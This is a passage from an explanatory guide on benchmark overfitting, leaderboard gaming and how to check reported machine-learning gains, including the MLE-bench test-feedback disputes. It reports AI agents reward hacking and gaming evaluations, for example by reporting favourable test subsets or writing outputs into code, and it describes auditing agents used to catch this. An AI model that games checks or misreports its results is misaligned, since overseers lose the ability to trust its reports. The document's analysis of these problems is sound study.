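Entries that were good at ordering patients by risk at A were also good at it at C. But an entry's utility at A or B did not predict its utility at C. Overfitting to repeated scores is unlikely to explain this, because teams had received scores only on hidden data from A, and the ranking of entries still carried over to hidden data from B.

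The alarm threshold may explain much of the difference, because utility depends on when the model raises an alarm and AUC does not. Suppose a model treats frequent blood tests as a sign of danger, and hospital C tests all its patients often. Every patient's risk score would rise, so their order would barely change, but the model would raise alarms for far too many of them. Reyna and colleagues report that entries which had learned one hospital's data-collection habits did particularly badly at C. According to the review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, utility at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

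In a recent contest for AI agents, public scores also predicted hidden scores better on one of the two tracks than on the other. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 for planning tasks and −0.13 for carrying tasks out. However, the reported p-values imply only about 11 teams per track, so the second figure is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

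### Splits that can reveal a shift

**Grouped splits** keep all the rows from one group in the same fold. Grouping by patient keeps near-duplicate rows together, but to study shift, the agent should group by whatever will be new when the model is used. If the model will serve new hospitals, all of a hospital's rows should be in the same fold, because a split by patient would leave every hospital in the training data.

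A grouped split can detect reliance on features that differ between the known groups. It can't detect a change that is absent from all of them, such as a new disease. The result can also depend heavily on which group the agent holds out. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* reports that a model trained at one Boston hospital did as well at a second hospital as in cross-validation. A model trained at the second and tested at the first did significantly worse.

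With **time-based splits**, an agent trains a model on past data and validates it on a later period. It might train on January to June and validate on July, then train on January to July and validate on August. If users will need forecasts a month ahead, the agent should leave a month's gap between the training and validation data. A score that falls steadily from one validation period to the next suggests that the model will need regular retraining.

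A time-based split can detect gradual change and patterns that have already broken, but not a future break. *Kaggle Chronicles* gives an example from the M5 contest, in which teams forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart. Many teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the five previous years, so a test on those years could easily have supported the multiplier too. The pattern broke in June 2016. Some of the top 100 public teams fell far down the ranking, and some teams that had avoided multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

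Such upheavals are unusual. *Kaggle Chronicles* reports that public and private scores across Kaggle contests differ on average by about 5–10% of the range of public scores. A stock-price contest run by the trading firm Optiver was another exception. Public scores became nearly perfect, while scores on market data from after the deadline improved only slightly.

**Adversarial validation** checks whether new inputs look different from the training inputs, and doesn't need labels for the new ones:

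1. Mark every training row with 0 and every new row with 1, and remove the real labels.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and measure its AUC on out-of-fold predictions.
3. If the AUC is well above 0.5, find out which features the classifier relies on.

The classifier can also help the agent build a more relevant validation score. Let *p*(*x*) be its calibrated probability that row *x* is new. The agent can give each labelled validation row the weight:

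*w*(*x*) = [*p*(*x*) / (1 − *p*(*x*))] × (*n*_train / *n*_new)

With equal numbers of training and new rows, a training row with *p*(*x*) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with *p*(*x*) = 0.2 gets 0.25. The weighted score depends mostly on the training rows that resemble the new data. The weighting fails if the new data include cases unlike any training row, because no training row can be given more weight to represent them.

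A high AUC doesn't prove that the model will do worse. In the X-ray example, a classifier could identify a fourth hospital almost perfectly from the lettering on its images, but the lettering doesn't affect the lungs-only pipeline. The model can also do worse when the AUC is near 0.5. If shoppers see the same prices on the same days of the week but buy less, the inputs look unchanged while the correct forecasts are lower. Only labelled data from the new period can reveal that kind of shift.

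On most MLE-bench tasks, adversarial validation should give an AUC near 0.5, because the test rows are a random sample of the original training data. An agent that runs this check learns that its random folds are a fair guide to the test score, but learns nothing about the data its model would receive in deployment.

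## When does raising a leaderboard score become gaming the metric?

The X-ray pipeline that relied on the type of machine broke no contest rule, but its score was a misleading guide to how well it would work at a new hospital. Researchers often discuss such failures as examples of Goodhart's law, which also covers much more deliberate ways to raise a score.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. Kaggle contestants have targeted public leaderboard scores for years, and in most contests those scores still predict the private ones well. The better-known version of Goodhart's claim, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is therefore too pessimistic for leaderboards if taken literally.

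How badly a measure fails depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case, in which the measured score *M* is the true goal *G* plus an error *ξ*:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

If quality *G* and error *ξ* are independent and normally distributed, a higher score *M* always means a higher expected *G*, though expected *G* rises by less than *M* does, as in the shrinkage formula for the best of many candidates. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, a higher *M* can mean a lower expected *G* among the top scores, which the paper calls a strong Goodhart's law.

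Suppose an agent writes 1,000 scripts whose true accuracies are spread evenly between 80% and 90%. Five of them contain a scoring bug and report 100%, although their true accuracy averages 85%. If the agent keeps the 50 scripts with the highest scores, their true accuracy averages 89.3%. If it keeps only the top five, the average is 85%, the same as picking at random would give.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

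*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. All four occur in machine-learning contests, though some cases fit the mechanisms better than others.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Picking the script with the best validation score is very similar, because part of its lead is luck. Leakage fits this mechanism less well, because it inflates scores systematically.

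**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the usual relationship between the metric and the goal does not hold. The coin-tossing contestant is a good example, because the blend was so unusual that its public score no longer predicted its private one. Distribution shift fits this definition poorly, because the data change for reasons unrelated to the search.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns to reward long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better. Yan and colleagues found that people who did more re-weighting of ensembles tended to finish higher, perhaps because they had more good models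 to re-weight. An agent that copies the re-weighting without building the models would not necessarily finish higher. The X-ray shortcut is only a partial match because the portable machine, though it doesn't cause pneumonia, does help predict it at two of the hospitals.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires someone who games the measure for their own ends, such as an entrant who trains on stolen test answers. The bug that gave a perfect log loss to any set of predictions fits this category poorly because nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

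An averaging gain that repeats on fresh data fits none of the four Goodhart mechanisms when judged against the contest's stated goal. If a contest asks for low log loss and averaging five models lowers it on new cases, the measure and the stated goal have improved together. The gain can still be a Goodhart failure when judged against the purpose behind the contest. Netflix, for example, concluded that the blend that won the Netflix Prize was not worth running. The closest mechanism is extremal, because a small blend served the company's purpose and a very large one did not.

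### The MLE-bench dispute

MLE-bench depends heavily on trust. Each team prepares the data with the official scripts and runs its agent on its own computers, so it has the test answers and the grading code. A team could let its agent see test grades while it works, and the grading reports the team submits would not show this.

In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (February 2026) submitted results for LoongFlow, a Baidu agent that had won medals in 62.7% of contests. LoongFlow evolves a population of programs, and another GitHub user, AtrixTang, pointed out that its code graded each candidate against the true test answers and used the grade to steer the search. AtrixTang compared this to training on the test set and asked for a separate leaderboard. A third user suggested labels showing which teams had published their code and avoided test feedback, but AtrixTang replied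 that disclosing a method doesn't make it valid.

Test feedback moves overfitting to the test set, where the benchmark can't detect it, so AtrixTang's further claim that it removes the possibility of overfitting is wrong. Part of the benefit would still be real, because better feedback also helps an agent find better scripts. When Toledo and colleagues let their agents use test scores throughout, medal rates on MLE-bench Lite rose by 9 to 17 points, though LoongFlow's gain may have been larger or smaller.

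A maintainer replied that teams did not have to publish their source code or full methods, and accepted the entry on 20 February. Chan and colleagues' code repository then marked LoongFlow and another agent, Disarray, in a column headed "Known Leakage", which was based on teams' own reports of using leaked test labels.

In March the maintainers moved both entries to a separate table. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot* dates this to 23 March. A GitHub issue posted the same day, which Jin and colleagues cite, complained that the maintainers had applied the separation inconsistently. It made these claims about four agents:

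| Agent | Medal rate | Alleged use of test grades | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | The team reported using test feedback but published no code | Separate table |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 (Baidu) | 64.4% | Grades guided the search, according to code in its repository | Main board |
| LoongFlow (Baidu) | 62.7% | Grades guided the search and could stop it | Separate table |
| KAPSO (Leeroo) | 50.7% | The search stopped at the first medal | Main board |

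The Famou-Agent team denied the allegation and said that its agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. According to the issue, the only MLE-bench evaluator in the team's repository graded candidates on the test set and gave them a bonus for each medal level. The team emptied the repository on 15 March and had not published code that supported its denial.

This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the submitted runs used test grades. The evaluator was an example written for one contest, and a rival entrant noted that the linked code belonged to an earlier version of the agent. Machine Heart reports that the 64.4% result used no private feedback, but the article is favourable to Baidu and gives no independent evidence.

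KAPSO's developers had disclosed their stopping rule in a paper. A run of up to 20 submissions can stop after any of them or never win a medal, so the rule gives the agent one of 21 possible outcomes, or less than five bits of information. That is far too little to learn thousands of test labels, but it can raise the medal rate a lot. Suppose each submission has an independent 30% chance of a medal. An agent that must choose one blindly wins 30% of the time, while an agent that can stop at the first medal in ten tries wins 97%. Submissions from one run usually resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller.

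The issue's author checked all 28 entries on the main board and found that only 15 had published a complete implementation, eight had published part of one, and five had published neither code nor a technical report. A team that disclosed its use of test feedback risked being separated from the main board, but it would have counted as compliant if it had disclosed nothing. The author therefore proposed a single board with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback.

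AtrixTang's case for separate boards seems stronger the more readers look mainly at the ranking, because a column doesn't correct a medal rate that test feedback has raised. But separate boards work only if someone can check the entries. Calling unverified entries clean would also mislead readers, so those entries need their own label.

### An accusation that is hard to answer

Code alone may not settle such a dispute, as a later thread shows. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted an agent from the company Dalpha and stated that it chose its submissions by cross-validation alone. In April, another user noticed that the agent's file-checking tool ran the full grading command, which prints the score and medal thresholds. MLE-bench's official checking tool hides the score.

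BenMyoung answered that Dalpha's tool discarded the output, so the agent learned only whether its file was valid. Developers had used the logged output for debugging early on. The published part of the code supports this answer, but the function that ran the command isn't public, so Dalpha may have followed the rules without being able to prove it.

Another user found that the agent's code for one contest shared six design choices with the winning human solution from 2022. The agent had scored at least 0.855 in that contest, while the best score from any other agent was 0.836. The user accepted that a language model could have learned the design from public Kaggle material in its training data. In that case the agent's developers would have done nothing wrong, but the score would partly measure how well the model recalled that material.

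The maintainers paused new submissions in a note dated 24 April 2026. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) submitted an entry in May anyway, to put the results on record. The entry includes a new disclosure statement, in which a team confirms that its software doesn't show the agent "signals derived from the held-out test set during rollouts" (a rollout is one run of the agent).

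In autumn 2026, Jin and colleagues still described submissions as paused. They add that the fairness concerns also covered outside knowledge, such as web search results. The public record contains no ruling on the allegation against Famou-Agent. Its entry was still on the leaderboard in June, when Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) consulted it for *Why Solve It Twice?*.

### Headlines that need no forbidden feedback

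The disclosure statement covers what an agent sees during a run, but developers can still look at the test grades afterwards, change the agent and try again. Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, report medals on 19 of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite (86.4%) from a campaign in which test grades influenced later development. They state that this is not the success rate of an agent working without such feedback.

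Four of their solutions also drew on external sources or historical records. In a contest about requests for free pizza, the solution looked up the outcomes and got a perfect score. If all four counted as failures, the total would fall to 15 medals, or 68%. A corrected score could be higher, because the agent might have won some of those medals without outside help, or lower, because the other solutions may have problems of their own.

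Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia also list three confirmations of each result, and each set contains 19 medals. For five contests, however, all three confirmations used the same prediction file, so the agreement is weak evidence of how often a fresh run would succeed.

Kim and colleagues' agent, HASTE, stores lessons from earlier contests and uses them in later ones. On its first attempts, it won medals in nine of the 22 Lite contests (40.9%). The researchers then reran only the 13 contests without a medal, with more lessons available, and HASTE won medals in eight of them. The headline figure of 77.3% combines these eight with the original nine.

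A second try can raise the medal total even if the agent learns nothing. If each try at a contest had an independent 40.9% chance of a medal, two tries would give a 65% chance of at least one. A second try would help less in practice because real contests differ in difficulty, so lessons may well explain much of HASTE's improvement. The evaluation lacks a control that reruns the same 13 contests without the extra lessons.

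The researchers' other results suggest that luck can help or hurt HASTE. In a separate experiment on eight contests, they ran it without lessons. It won gold in an eye-disease contest that it had failed the first time, but no medal in the pizza contest, where it had previously won silver. Rerunning only the contests it had failed would add the gold to its total without removing the silver.

The contrast with a "cold start" is also weaker than it sounds, because HASTE already had between 5 and 59 lessons at its first attempt, depending on the contest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the 77.3% comes from one campaign, which they still need to repeat. In the eight-contest experiment, HASTE won medals in all eight with relevant lessons and in five without any. However, some of the relevant lessons came from earlier attempts at the same contests, so the experiment is weak evidence of transfer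 to new contests.

The choice of contests can also change a score. The Orze entry reports medals in 20 of 22 contests, or 90.9%. It omits the taxi-fare contest, where the agent won no medal, citing an error in the grader, and replaces it with the practice contest about spaceship passengers, which isn't on the official list of 22. On the official list, the same results give 19 medals, or 86.4%. The results also come from a single run, as warlockee discloses, while Chan and colleagues recommend at least three.

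Hardware and running time are also uncontrolled. Chan and colleagues recommend 24 hours with one A10 graphics processor, but only ask teams to report departures from this. Entries on the main board used anything from one older V100 processor to two H100s, and ran for 12 to 36 hours. After 24 hours, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent ranked 15 percentile points higher with eight processors than with one.

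That gain is comparable in size to some estimates of the benefit from test feedback, but more computation can produce better predictions, which should remain better on fresh data. The gain is misleading only if someone credits all of it to the agent's design.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot rankings have a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

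If 27 versions were equally good and their rating errors independent, the highest-rated one would be overrated by about two standard errors. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points. The versions a company tests are not identical, so part of the winner's lead would normally be real.

HASTE's headline figure also depends on choosing among results after seeing them. On Chatbot Arena, however, new votes keep arriving after a model's release and can gradually correct a lucky rating. MLE-bench scores every attempt on the same test rows, so only a new run or new data can show that a score was lucky.

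Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is more like preparing for a familiar exam than picking a lucky result, because the model got better at answering the kinds of question that Arena users ask. The gain may not carry over to other uses.

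The site's operators disputed parts of the study, arguing that it isn't unfair if one company chooses to submit more versions than another. But the selection bias remains even if every company is allowed to do this, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford 27 versions.

### Where optimisation becomes cheating

Optimisation is permitted if it uses only the information that the rules allow, even if an agent trains thousands of models, averages them and pursues gains in the fifth decimal place. Bespoke Labs, which runs 24-hour tests of agents, lets them submit as often as they like and returns a validation score each time, but never shows them their test scores. The agents can overfit the validation data, but they can't use repeated submissions to find a lucky test score.

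In careless overfitting, the agent or its developer believes a score that is too high. Examples include computing target encodings before splitting the data into folds and reporting the best of 100 scripts without testing it on fresh data. This wastes effort and can mislead readers, but a sound test set will usually expose it.

Deliberate exploitation means knowingly using a flaw in the grader, or the answers themselves, to get a score without doing the task. Chan and colleagues list four MLE-bench contests in which the data reveal the answers or make a perfect or near-perfect score trivial. An agent that exploited all four could raise its medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points. The maintainers put off fixing these contests until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating the existing leaderboard.

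A perfect score in one of these contests doesn't show that an agent was meant to cheat. The developers of one agent found that it had used labels hidden in the test files, then reported the flaw and published the logs. Machine Heart treats Disarray's zero error on location tasks as evidence of cheating, but one of the four flawed contests is about smartphone location, and an agent could have found that flaw while routinely inspecting the data.

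Whether a team disclosed its method is a separate question from whether its score is valid. LoongFlow's developers published code that revealed the test feedback, and KAPSO's developers described their stopping rule. Neither team hid its method, so it would be unfair to call them dishonest on this evidence. But their medal rates are not comparable with those of agents that never used test grades.

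AI researchers call it reward hacking when optimising an imperfect measure raises the score without a matching improvement in the intended goal. Agents can do this without being told to cheat. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that wrote faster versions of small programs for graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast each program ran by itself, and the researchers then measured how much of the speed-up remained in a full training run. The reward-hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for a version improved by an automated process, and 39% for an agent designed by people. With only 38 test cases, the gap between 32% and 39% is three cases.

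That automated process also used hidden grades, keeping a rewritten agent only if it scored better on held-out data. Srikanth and colleagues avoided the problem raised in the LoongFlow dispute by testing the final agent on four benchmarks that had not been used for selection. It matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four. Hidden grades can therefore be a legitimate development tool, provided the reported result comes from separate data.

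### Estimates of AI research ability

People also use MLE-bench scores to judge how well AI can do machine-learning research. If test feedback, leaks or repeated attempts have inflated a score, they may overestimate how well an agent would handle a new problem with no answers to check against.

The upward trend doesn't depend on the disputed entries. The issue's author found no test feedback in the source code of MLEvolve. That agent won medals in 61.3% of contests in 12 hours, compared with 17% for the best agent in late 2024. Some of that rise may come from faster processors and MLEvolve's stored knowledge about similar tasks, rather than from its better search method.

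Inflated scores can also lead people to underestimate progress. If an agent with test feedback scores 77.8%, a new agent that scores 65% without it looks like a step backwards, even if it is the best agent without such feedback. Readers who learn about the dispute may dismiss every high score, including the valid ones.

Other errors make agents look weaker than they are. An agent with a poor selection rule may write a medal-winning script and submit a different one. Chan and colleagues also list contests with missing data or faulty test sets, which may cause low scores. Steel.dev's outdated summary, *Coding agent benchmark*, gives the top score as about 17% and credits it to AIDE with Claude 3.5. On the official board, that score belongs to AIDE with o1-preview, and the Claude version had 7.6%.

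Exploiting a flawed contest can require skill. An agent that finds test labels in an obscure file has shown that it can inspect data carefully, which is useful in research. But the resulting medal is evidence of that skill only, and someone who reads it as evidence of good modelling will overestimate the agent's modelling ability and overlook its ability to inspect data.

Even a clean medal rate covers only part of research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that OpenAI acknowledges MLE-bench concentrates on clear problems with clean data and simple metrics. In ordinary research, people often have to decide what to measure before they can improve it. An agent that is excellent at raising a given score could still be poor at noticing when that score is the wrong one to raise.

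## How can a reported gain be checked?

Suppose an agent reports that its new solution classifies images with 85.5% accuracy, 0.5 percentage points better than the previous one. The agent scored 300 candidates by five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 labelled images. The winner blends six models, from three network designs with two random seeds each, and averages predictions over five folds and eight altered copies of each image. A reviewer has the agent's code and logs, the previous solution, and 4,000 labelled images that nobody has used to develop either solution.

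### Count the candidates and the rows

A score of 85% accuracy on 5,000 rows has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the 300 candidates were equally good and their score errors had a correlation of 0.9, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.46 points better than it is. Selection could therefore explain nearly all of the reported gain. With 50,000 rows, the same search would inflate the best score by only about 0.15 points, and most of the gain would need another explanation.

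The count of attempts should include every blend, set of weights and threshold that the agent scored, as well as any unreported earlier runs. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day run on CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for forecasting ecosystem carbon. The agent, Codex, made no progress on the validation data for nearly 40 hours. It then trained 80 to 100 models and built a blend in about 277 steps from 1,449 candidate predictions. The validation error fell by 37%, but the reported test error was 25% higher than the starting solution's.

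The results table labels the validation score as an ensemble's and the test score as a single model's, so part of the gap may come from comparing different predictors. A reviewer should check that both scores come from the same predictor.

### Search for leaks

Before using any fresh rows, the reviewer can read the code for steps that use validation labels, such as target encoding before the split. The reviewer can also shuffle all the labels at random and rerun the final script, which can catch some leaks that are hard to see in the code. The shuffled labels have no relation to the images, so a sound script should do no better than always predicting the most common class. If it does clearly better, validation labels are probably reaching the model.

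The label-shuffling test misses leaks through copied rows, because shuffling usually gives two copies of an image different labels. The reviewer has to look for duplicates and related images separately.

### Score both solutions on untouched rows

The reviewer now runs both finished solutions on the 4,000 untouched images. On 70 of them, only the new solution is right, and on 50, only the old one is. On the other 3,880, both are right or both are wrong. With *b* wins, *c* losses and *n* rows:

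gain = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 20/4,000 = 0.5 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √119.9/4,000 = 0.27 points

The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.04 points, so it is unclear whether the gain is real. If the two solutions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would occur about 8% of the time. The best estimate is still a gain of 0.5 points, which may be enough reason to adopt a solution that needs no extra computation to run, but is a weaker reason to adopt one that needs 240 predictions per image.

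This is a paired test, because it compares the solutions image by image. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 0.80 points, three times the paired figure, because it would ignore that both solutions tend to misclassify the same images. For log loss, the reviewer can take the difference in loss on each row and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. If several images come from one patient, the test should treat the patient as the unit.

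If the solutions' predictions continue to differ on 3% of images, the reviewer needs about 9,400 images for an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 0.5 points. Fixing that number in advance is important because adding images until the result looks significant will confirm too many false gains.

Other results would point to different causes:

- With 61 wins and 59 losses, selection would be the likeliest explanation for the reported gain, although a true gain of half a point would still be possible.
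- If the new solution were three points worse than the old one, picking one of 300 similar candidates could not easily explain it. The reviewer should suspect a leak or a blend with many fitted weights.
- If both solutions scored three points lower than before, the new images are probably harder or come from a different source.

The reviewer should also score the fold models one by one, because fold averaging can hide an inflated out-of-fold score.

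The previous solution needs rescoring too, since its published score may be too good. The original CarbonGlobe protocol chose among saved versions of a model by their test scores, which gave an error of 0.571. When Zhong and colleagues chose by validation score instead, the error was 0.604, partly because they also trained on 10% less data. Claude Opus later reached 0.515, which is 15% below 0.604 but only 10% below 0.571.

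If there are no untouched rows, nested cross-validation can test the search procedure instead, at the cost of several more full searches.

### Separate better models from averaging

The reviewer then scores simpler versions on the same images. Suppose a much larger test set, which can measure tenths of a point, gives these results:

| Solution | Predictions per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Previous solution | 1 | 85.0% |
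| Best single new model, trained once on all the data | 1 | 85.0% |
| New recipe with one seed per design | 120 | 85.4% |
| Full blend | 240 | 85.5% |
| Previous solution, averaged over 30 training runs and eight altered copies | 240 | 85.4% |

Here the gain is real but comes almost entirely from averaging. The best new model is no better than the old one, and the old one improves nearly as much when the same number of its predictions are averaged. Dropping the second seed would halve the computation and lower the score by 0.1 points.

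If the best single new model had scored 85.4%, most of the gain would have come from a better model. If the averaged previous solution had stayed at 85.0%, the three new designs would be useful together because they make different mistakes, even though none is better alone. The reviewer should choose the best single model by its validation score, because choosing it by its score on the test images would bring back selection bias.

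A baseline can also use the same computing resources as the search. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus the same eight processors and 12 hours as in their main experiment, but allowed it only to tune existing settings. On the genomics benchmark DART-Eval, tuning improved the score by 2.7%, compared with an average of 6.1% for the unrestricted agent. On Mars-Bench, which uses images of Mars, the figures were 4.3% and 45.9%. Tuning therefore explains only part of these gains. However, the unrestricted agent could also build ensembles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra gain came from better models and how much from averaging predictions.

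Zhong and colleagues' extra instructions for agents required the main submission to be a single model, trained on the same seeds and folds as the baseline. An agent could submit an ensemble of different models as a second entry, but not an average of one design over many seeds. This is a sensible rule for any report, because readers can then see both the single model's gain and the ensemble's.

The report should also include how much compute each prediction takes. With those instructions, Claude Opus produced solutions for three image benchmarks that took more than ten times as long to run as the originals. On CarbonGlobe, it found a design that was more accurate and about 500 times faster.

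### Repeat the whole agent run

Rerunning the final script with new seeds shows whether the result depends on lucky starting weights. The rerun keeps all the agent's earlier choices, so it can't show how often the agent would find an equally good solution. Measuring that requires the agent to start again from the original data.

Zhong and colleagues ran an agent using Claude Opus four times on PFDelta, a benchmark about electricity grids. The agent cut the error by 64.4% in the reported run and by 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4% in the other three. It found a key change to the training objective in only two of the four runs. Rerunning the script from the reported run would probably have given about 64% each time. That figure fairly describes that solution, but the four-run average of 47.9% is a better guide to what the agent will deliver. Gains varied less on DART-Eval, where all four runs gave between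 5.8% and 6.4%.

A check of a reported gain should also count failed runs. Gemini often ended a run without saving a usable model, and Zhong and colleagues then ran it again. It succeeded on the first run for only 13 of 20 benchmarks. On one of the other seven, its result was the best of any agent but came from its fifth run. These repeats didn't select for high scores, but the average doesn't show how often a user would get no usable model.

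Suppose five new runs of the agent in the invented claim give gains of 0.5, 0.1, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3 points on the untouched images. The average is 0.26 points with a standard error of 0.14. With only five runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.14 to 0.66. The interval also doesn't account for chance in the selection of test images, because all five runs share them. The original run should stay out of this average if its developers published it because it did well.

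Small differences between agents can take many runs to confirm. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 agent attempts. The variation remained at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a language model always choose its most likely next word. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a 2-point gain for coding agents on 500 tasks took about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, so a half-point gain would take about 144.

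Many headline results come from very few runs. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 MLE-bench contests, or 76.0%, from a single 48-hour run. The agent leads its closest named rival by four medals, or 5.3 percentage points. If luck is independent between contests, a single run at that medal rate has a standard error of up to 4.9 points, so the order of the two agents could easily change if they were run again.

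Chan and colleagues ask teams to report the mean and standard error of their repeated runs. Ko and colleagues also use a paired comparison. They ran each search method three times on 17 tasks and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks. Their best method raised the average percentile by 6.7 with a standard error of 2.5, which is reasonable evidence of a gain, although it was the best of five. Another method raised it by 1.7 with the same standard error, which could easily be chance.

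### Test the gain where people will use the model

A gain can pass all these checks and still disappear at a new hospital or in a later month. To test for this, the reviewer needs labelled data from the new setting, or at least a grouped or time-based split of the existing data. Suppose that on 4,000 images from a new hospital, the new solution has 58 wins and 62 losses. Its gain is now −0.1 points, which is 0.6 points below the original gain. The standard error of that difference is about 0.39 points, so this is only weak evidence that the advantage depends on the original data.

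### What an organiser can do

An organiser can prevent many of these problems by keeping the test labels and the scoring program away from the agent, as in *AIRA_2*. In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues gave agents research code and data as originally published. The agents gamed the evaluation in five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set or writing the final outputs directly into the code.

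In the main experiment, the test data were in a separate container, a second agent did the scoring, and a third read the full logs for signs of cheating and flagged no runs. Auditing agents from three companies had all caught the five pilot cases, but those cases were severe, so catching them is weak evidence that the agents would catch a subtle leak.

Kaggle hides even the test inputs in some contests. According to Packt, entrants submit a notebook of code, which runs on the real test data only after submission. This stops entrants from studying the test inputs and lets the organiser limit the computation per prediction.

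Submission limits reduce how much an entrant can learn from scores, but they work only if entrants can't open extra accounts. DrivenData's *Code submission format* allows one account per person and disqualifies anyone who tries to get around the limit. It also requires winners to document their solutions, which helps a reviewer run the checks above.

The final test set works best if each entrant uses it once. On Kaggle, entrants usually choose two solutions before they see any private scores, according to Packt. In a DrivenData forum thread, *Will there be a hidden private test set or the final ranking*, the organiser told entrants that their best submission would be selected automatically. One entrant took this to mean the best private score and objected that it rewards people for resubmitting with new seeds. The organiser replied only that entrants were limited to three submissions a day.

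The objection was sound if that reading was right. Three submissions a day for 60 days make 180. If all 180 were equally good and had independent errors, the best private score would be about 2.7 standard errors too high, compared with 0.56 for the better of two submissions.

### The Ladder

Instead of limiting submissions, an organiser can limit what each score reveals. The algorithm in *The Ladder* publishes a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, η:

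1. Calculate the new submission's error on the public rows.
2. If it is lower than the last published error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
3. Otherwise, show the last published error again.

If the margin is 0.01 and the published error is 0.15, a submission with an error of 0.145 leaves the published error unchanged, while one with an error of 0.138 lowers it to 0.14. Entrants can still get credit for small real improvements by combining them until the total exceeds the margin.

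The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. With *k* submissions, *n* rows and a suitable margin η, the published error stays within roughly (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the lowest true error among the submissions, up to a constant factor. The proof works because an error between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so an entrant sees few new scores, however many submissions they make. As *k* grows, this bound grows with the cube root of ln(*kn*), much more slowly than the coin-tossing blend's inflation, which grows with √*k*.

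The guarantee is still very loose for a typical contest. For 4,000 rows and 400 submissions, the formula allows an error of up to about 21 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. That is about twice the roughly 10 points that the coin-tossing blend gains on an ordinary leaderboard of that size.

In practice the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Among 400 random submissions, an average of only six or seven would set a new record, even without a margin, so an attacker has few useful lists to blend. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 labels, the final score was no further from the truth than the score of the luckiest single list would be.

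Blum and Hardt used a version that calculates its margin as one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. The invented gain of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.27, would therefore appear on the leaderboard, although it fails the usual 95% test. They acknowledge that this rule is a heuristic, because it doesn't correct for repeated testing.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality contest through the Ladder. Among the top ten, this swapped two places in the private ranking and reordered three in the public ranking. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a reliable ranking, but not that it improves one. On the private data, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the public leader after correction for multiple tests.

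An entrant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test rows needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many rows. The one-bit version of the Ladder that Bertran and colleagues gave to agents reveals even less information than the original.

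### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only record scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method that answers questions about any model. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each model's score on the training data with its score on held-out data:

1. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, return the training score.
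2. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

As long as the training score is accurate, the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out rows, so they remain nearly as useful for testing as unused rows. The use of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that prevents any single row from noticeably changing the answers.

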